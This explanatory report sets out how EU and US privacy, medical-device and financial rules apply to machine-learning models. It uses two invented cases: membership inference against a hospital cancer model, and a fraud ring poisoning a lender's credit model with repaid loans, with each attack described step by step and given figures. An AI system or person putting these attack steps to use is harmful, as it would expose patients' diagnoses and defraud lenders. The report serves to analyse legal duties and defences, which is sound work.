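This is an easy way to compare training settings or notice that a new version has become riskier, but it cannot show that a model is anonymous. For a model trained on 10,000 patients, 3.6 percentage points is 360 people, and the estimate does not identify them. The image tests also used everyday pictures and handwritten digits, not medical scans.

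### Legal basis, requests and deletion

If a model contains personal data, its owner needs a legal basis for using the model as well as for training it. An organisation that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, such as detecting threats to a computer system. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way to do so. Finally, the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own interest, taking into account what those people could reasonably expect. They also have a right to object.

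The GDPR also prohibits the use of health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EDPB's opinion did not analyse those exceptions, so it leaves open the important question of when hospitals can rely on them.

Patients could also ask what data the model contains about them and, on certain grounds, demand that the hospital erase that data. The Hamburg commissioner limits such requests to a system's inputs and outputs. If they also cover the model, they are hard to fulfil, because a patient's data can't be looked up in the model's parameters. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report outputs containing their data, along with the prompts that produced them, and then try to remove the data by unlearning. Since unlearning gave unclear results on financial documents, retraining without the person's records is the surest method, provided the developer can still identify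 those records.

Retraining a small model can be cheap. Each of the electrocardiogram models that Knolle's group trained would have cost about $11 in rented computing time. Pretraining a large language model again would cost far more, but a hospital that had only fine-tuned one could return to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the use of the data, or order the developer to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model. Erasing only the dataset would leave whatever the model had memorised. The measure must be proportionate, and the authority may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and whether retraining would be enough.

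### Buying a model that someone trained unlawfully

Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on patient records without a legal basis. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- **The company uses the model itself, and it still contains personal data.** Authorities decide case by case whether this use is lawful too. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training should count in the assessment.
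- **A clinic buys the model, and it still contains personal data.** The clinic should have checked where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach and whether a regulator or court had found a violation. The greater the risk to the patients in the training data, the more thorough the check should be.
- **The company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** The GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, so the unlawful training does not affect later users. It still applies to the records of new patients that a clinic enters, and the authority can still act against the company over the training.

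Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive. National law may also be stricter. Italy, for instance, prohibits the use of data processed in violation of data protection rules.

The Hamburg Commissioner holds that violations during training are the developer's responsibility and never make it unlawful for someone else to use the model. A clinic that relied on this view could lose a model it had paid for if another authority followed the EDPB and ordered the model deleted. The clinic would be safer asking the seller for patient-level attack results before buying.

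### The position in December 2026

The Court of Justice has since clarified what counts as personal data, in a case that did not involve a trained model. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing EU banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed them to a third party in pseudonymised form, without direct identifiers. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, the court ruled in September 2025 that whether such data are personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collected the data, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025).

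By the same reasoning, a model might be personal data for the hospital that trained it but not for a company that stores it and knows nothing about the patients. It would be harder to argue that a model anyone can download is not personal data, because some of those people may know a patient's details.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have limited the law to organisations that can identify the person the data describe, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states rejected it in their negotiating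 position of 21 October 2026, which keeps the current definition and asks the EDPB for guidelines on when data count as anonymous.

The Commission also wanted the GDPR to name legitimate interest as a basis for developing and using AI. Member states opposed the proposal in April 2026 but approved a version of it in October. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that companies could now use almost any personal data for AI without consent. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the existing article on legal bases would still apply, with a right to object. Either way, a legal basis for training would not make the resulting model anonymous.

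A further exception would allow some use of sensitive data in AI. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (September 2026) describes it as covering "incidental and residual" data. If that limit remains, the exception would help developers whose web text happens to include health details more than it would help hospitals that deliberately train on patient records.

None of these changes is law yet. Rudl reports that the European Parliament should agree its position in February, and negotiations with the member states can begin only after that. Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI) has consulted on personal data in AI models (*Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, 2025). The Hamburg paper predates the EDPB's opinion, which national authorities should take into account when they investigate. A hospital or bank would therefore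 take a risk by relying on the paper alone.

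## What an attack would mean for a hospital, a bank or an insurer

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of someone inferring patients' or customers' data from a model in use at a hospital, bank or insurer, or of someone poisoning such a model. Two hypothetical cases illustrate the possible consequences. In the first, a criminal works out which patients' records trained a hospital's cancer model. In the second, a fraud ring poisons a lender's credit model by repaying small loans. Existing rules deal fairly well with stolen records and ordinary fraud but less well with attacks on models, mainly because most reporting duties begin only when an institution discovers an incident.

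### A cancer model that reveals its patients

This case is invented. A US hospital has trained a model on the records of cancer patients only, to predict from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. Other clinics use the model through a website. A criminal who works at one of these clinics has stolen 5,000 people's blood test results from a laboratory, and 100 of those people are in the model's training data.

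Suppose a criminal has a list of 5,000 people, including 100 cancer patients whose records were used to train a model. The criminal runs a membership inference attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 10 of the cancer patients and wrongly flags about 5 of the other 4,900 people. The criminal sells these roughly 15 names to a data broker, and a life insurer uses the broker's information to set prices.

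The main US law on patient data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces. It applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers and to contractors that handle patient data for them.

| Step | Who is harmed | Who could notice | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the blood tests | All 5,000 people | The laboratory | Under HIPAA, the 5,000 people, HHS and usually the media |
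| Queries to the model | Nobody yet | The hospital, from its logs | Nobody, unless the queries count as a breach |
| Inference | 10 cancer patients and 5 people wrongly flagged | Only the criminal | The 10 patients and HHS, if it counts as a breach |
| Sale and use | The same 15 people | Anyone who questions a higher price | The applicant, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act |

The case involves a life insurer because US law bars health insurers from charging individuals more for being ill. HIPAA generally does not apply to life insurers or data brokers, so it offers little protection once the names reach them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that raises a price because of a broker's report must tell the applicant and name the broker. The applicant can then dispute errors in the report, which matters most to the five people who never had cancer. But a broker normally needs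 a person's consent to supply medical information for insurance, so a company trading in such a list would be breaking the law and might not send the required notice either.

### Whether an inferred diagnosis counts as a breach

According to HHS's *Breach Notification*, a breach is generally a use or disclosure of protected health information that the privacy rules do not permit and that compromises its security or privacy. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2020) also covers acquiring or accessing the information. The law presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that someone compromised the information. The hospital must consider at least four factors:

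- **The information and the risk of re-identification.** The model's output contains no names, but the criminal already has them, and the inferred fact is a cancer diagnosis.
- **Who received it.** The criminal intends to sell it.
- **Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it.** The hospital can see that someone sent the queries, but not what that person concluded from the answers.
- **How far the hospital has reduced the risk.** It can close the account, but it cannot take back an inference.

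These factors mostly point towards a breach, but they matter only if the criminal obtained protected health information from the hospital. HHS's page does not cover inferred diagnoses.

The hospital could argue that it disclosed nothing, because each answer was only a prediction about a blood test the user had supplied. It would have a stronger defence if it had de-identified the training records, since the privacy rules do not restrict de-identified data.

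On the other side, HIPAA's definition of disclosure includes divulging information in any manner, and a named person's presence in a cancer dataset is information about that person's health. When HHS proposed new security rules in January 2025, it took the view that HIPAA protects patient information in AI training data and prediction models. The Safe Harbor method of de-identification also fails if the hospital actually knows that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. An audit that showed the model exposing particular patients might give the hospital that knowledge, which creates an incentive for hospitals not to test their models.

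A hospital that trained on identifiable records and discovered this attack would be wise to treat it as a breach, since the hospital would have to prove that it was not one. If it had properly de-identified the records, it probably would not have to notify anyone. Encryption would not by itself exempt the hospital, because the notification rule exempts only information that unauthorised people cannot read, and the model has to give readable answers to work.

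The hospital would have 60 days from discovery to notify the 10 patients in writing, but it would not know which ones the criminal had identified. To find out, it could run the same attack on the logged blood tests, if it had kept the tests and a list of the people in the training data. If a contractor ran the model, the contractor would have up to 60 days to tell the hospital and would have to identify the affected patients as far as possible.

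For a breach affecting fewer than 500 people, the hospital can wait until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to notify HHS. If it discovered the attack on 10 January 2026, its report would not be due until 1 March 2027.

### Security rules for patient data

HIPAA's Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic patient information, including audit controls, which record activity in a system. Integrity checks, which confirm that nobody has improperly altered a record, are "addressable", which means that a hospital may use an alternative or explain why the measure is unreasonable. Audit controls could help reveal a membership inference attack, and integrity checks could help reveal poisoning.

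The proposed overhaul would make nearly all such measures compulsory. HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026 but moved the date to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. HHS also planned final changes to the Privacy Rule for August 2026, but those concern coordinated care and patients' access to their own records.

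The existing Security Rule remains enforceable. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* reports that recent enforcement has focused on basics such as accurate risk analysis, vendor supervision and responses to known vulnerabilities. A hospital that had read the research on membership inference attacks but left them out of its risk analysis could therefore face questions even if nobody had attacked its model.

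### What the FDA asks of device makers

If a company sold the cancer model as a medical device, it would also need to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA published draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025 that covers data poisoning, model inversion and data leakage. It asks companies to include the following in an application to sell a device:

- an assessment of the security risks specific to AI
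- the results of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and of tests with malformed inputs
- a description of controls against data leakage, including limits on access, any encryption, and de-identification of sensitive data

The draft suggests that companies guard against poisoning by authenticating and cleaning their data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. It also suggests using differential privacy to defend against some attacks that use forged data, and calls for companies to explain how they handled any loss of accuracy.

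The recommended tests could still miss the attack on the cancer model. The criminal sends valid blood tests from a legitimate account, so testing with malformed inputs or attempting a break-in would not reproduce the attack. The draft's list of AI threats includes data leakage, which is broad enough to cover membership inference, but does not name that attack. The FDA could close this gap in the final version by asking for attack results on individual patients.

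The draft is not binding, but companies already feel its effects. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in questions from the agency about AI security, including data poisoning and access to personal data. Some questions concerned devices that do not connect to the internet. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the draft is one of the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. FDA (2026) has also published a discussion paper that asks for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI.

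After a device goes on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. A poisoned model that missed tumours could lead to such a report if someone noticed the errors, but a model that diagnosed correctly while revealing who had cancer probably would not.

### A credit model poisoned with repaid loans

This case is also hypothetical. A model that predicts default is easier for an outsider to poison than the earlier loan-pricing model because it learns from whether borrowers repay, which they control.

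A lender offers up to $10,000 to applicants with a predicted default risk below 8%, offers up to $2,000 to those between 8% and 15%, and refuses anyone above 15%. A fraud ring notices that few of the lender's customers are self-employed couriers who have just moved house. It creates false applicants who fit this description.

| Stage | Loans to the group | Defaults | Default rate | Lender's offer |
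|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 200 | 20 | 10% | Up to $2,000 |
| After the ring repays 300 small loans | 500 | 20 | 4% | Up to $10,000 |
| After the ring defaults on 100 large loans | 600 | 120 | 20% | None |

The attack has four steps:

1. **Small loans.** The ring borrows $500 in each of 300 names and repays every loan, at a cost of about $30 each in interest. If it uses stolen identities, their owners are the first victims. The lender's fraud team might notice that many applicants share a phone or a bank account. A US bank that suspects fraud above a set amount must report it to the Treasury, usually within 30 days.
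2. **Retraining.** The lender retrains its model, which now rates the couriers as safe. Genuine couriers can borrow five times as much as before, although one in ten of them still defaults. Nobody has a duty to report anything, because nobody knows that the data are false.
3. **Large loans.** The ring takes out 100 loans of $10,000 and disappears with $1 million. The lender notices the losses, and a bank must report the suspected fraud. But it may not realise that anyone manipulated its model.
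4. **Aftermath.** The lender retrains again, and the model overestimates the couriers' risk. The lender refuses honest couriers it would once have accepted. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it must give them the main reasons or tell them that they can ask. The reasons might be "self-employed" and "recent change of address", which would not reveal the fraud.

The calculation treats the couriers as a separate group. A real model combines many facts about each applicant, so 300 loans might shift its predictions much less. The ring would also need 300 identities that passed the lender's checks. An employee of the lender might get the same result more easily by changing the repayment records directly.

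### US rules for lenders and insurers

US rules on customer data would do little in this case. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial institutions to protect customer information. Under the Federal Trade Commission's version of the rules, which covers nonbank lenders, a lender must report within 30 days if someone acquires unencrypted information about at least 500 customers without permission. This duty does not apply to the fraud ring's attack, which takes no customer information from the lender, but it could apply if someone extracted 500 customers' account numbers from a language model.

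Banks must also tell their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. Harm to the integrity of data can count, but only if the incident materially disrupts the bank or is reasonably likely to. Losing $1 million through an ordinary application form would seldom meet that standard at a large bank.

Rules on model quality are more relevant. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It describes good practice for testing a model before use, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring it afterwards. It also advises banks to examine models from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

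Comparing predictions with outcomes would not expose the ring before it took the large loans. The model predicts a 4% default rate for couriers, and the recorded rate is also 4% because the ring repaid its earlier loans. The lender's overall default rate would barely change. If it had made 50,000 genuine loans with 2,500 defaults, the ring's 300 repaid loans would lower the rate from 5.00% to 4.97%. A better warning sign would be that lending to an obscure group had more than doubled.

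The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against a bank if its poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models like the one in this case but excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover a language model that reads loan applications. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), regulators plan to ask for information on those excluded systems.

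New York's financial regulator, which supervises many banks and insurers, issued guidance on AI and cyber risk in October 2024. The guidance explains how the state's cybersecurity regulation applies to AI and creates no new duties. The regulator advises companies to assess the risks of the AI they use, check their suppliers, limit access to data and keep only the data they need. It also suggests watching for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract customer information, which is one of the few measures that could reveal an attack on a model as it happens.

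Under the New York regulation, cybersecurity events include attempts to misuse an information system, which arguably covers poisoning a model through false applications. A company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred. A loss of $1 million would normally be reportable only if it threatened a material part of the business or if another rule already required a report to a government body.

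### European rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and many other financial companies to manage risks to their computer systems, test their defences and supervise technology suppliers. They must also report major incidents, which can include damage to the integrity or authenticity of data. The first report is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The company must also tell customers if the incident affects their financial interests.

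Whether a poisoned model counts as a major incident under the act depends on measures such as the number of customers affected, the losses and how long the disruption lasts. The courier fraud might qualify at a small lender but not at a large one.

The GDPR normally requires the hospital to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Whether this rule applies to the cancer model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data.

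Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Confidentiality attacks should include membership inference and training data extraction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement and most other duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

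| System | Treatment under the AI Act | Duty to resist attacks applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Detection of financial fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring category | Not applicable |

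Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also gives these dates, and describes the first group as stand-alone systems in fields such as access to essential services. So in December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require any of these systems to resist poisoning.

Many existing systems will be exempt even after those dates. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. If it does not, a lender could keep retraining an old credit model on poisoned data without having to comply with Article 15.

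The European Union removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, but kept medical devices. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal protection and can replace parts of the Act. The rules for medical devices could therefore still change before they apply.

### What is on record

None of the three documented poisoning cases that NIST lists involved a hospital, bank or insurer. FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the financial industry, describes how criminals could poison credit and fraud models by relabeling fraudulent payments as legitimate, feeding false information to systems that keep learning, or tampering with outside data such as credit references. It cites no case in which this happened.

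In an ordinary health data breach, someone copies the records directly. A breach can supply the blood tests for an attack like the one on the cancer model, but it is not evidence that anyone carried out such an attack.

Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that unnamed people entered patient information from radiology at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York into AI tools without permission. The information included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates and medical record numbers, but not names or addresses. Weill Cornell found out on 6 September 2026 and published a notice on 5 November, 60 days later. It found no evidence that unauthorised people had gained access to the information.

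This was misuse of data by people who already had them, not an attack on a model. Weill Cornell suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. Stempniak does not report whether any of the tools had already used the data for training, which deleting the data would not undo.

Lists of AI incidents can also mislead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news reports. Its entry *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* describes the *Nature* audit of diagnostic models as an incident in which "The harm is realized, not just potential". But the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, and no patient is known to have been harmed. Counting such entries as real attacks would overstate the danger.

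### Why an attack could go unseen

The absence of known cases could mean that attacks are rare, or that nobody detects them. Membership inference leaves little to detect. The attack on the cancer model needs only one query per person, so a criminal could spread the queries over 100 days, at 50 a day. If the hospital had published the model for download, the criminal could run it on a private computer and leave no trace at the hospital.

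Victims see only the consequences of an attack, which could have other causes. Someone who pays more for life insurance may blame age or family history. Even a patient who suspected a leak would have many other possible sources to check before the model, such as a pharmacy, a laboratory or a stolen phone.

Poisoning can look like an ordinary failure. Fraudsters already build up good credit by repaying small debts, then borrow as much as they can and vanish. A lender would probably attribute the courier losses to this kind of fraud without checking whether the repaid loans had also changed its model. The FDA warns that users may be less likely to notice a change in a medical device's performance when people are less involved in the process. One doctor may also see the prediction and another the patient's eventual outcome, so neither can compare the two.

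Reports can also stay out of public view. US banks must keep their suspicious activity reports confidential, and HHS's public list covers only breaches affecting 500 or more people, so an attack that exposed ten cancer patients would not appear on it.

But criminals also have easier options. Someone who can steal blood tests can often steal diagnoses too, and lying on one loan application takes less work than repaying 300 loans. So these attacks are probably rare so far, but the public record is not enough to tell how rare.

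Institutions could make attacks easier to investigate at modest cost. A hospital could log queries to its models and look for users whose queries do not match patients at their clinic. A lender could keep a copy of every training set and store cryptographic hashes that would reveal later changes. After a suspicious loss, it could retrain the model without the suspect borrowers' earlier loans and check whether the new model makes different decisions.
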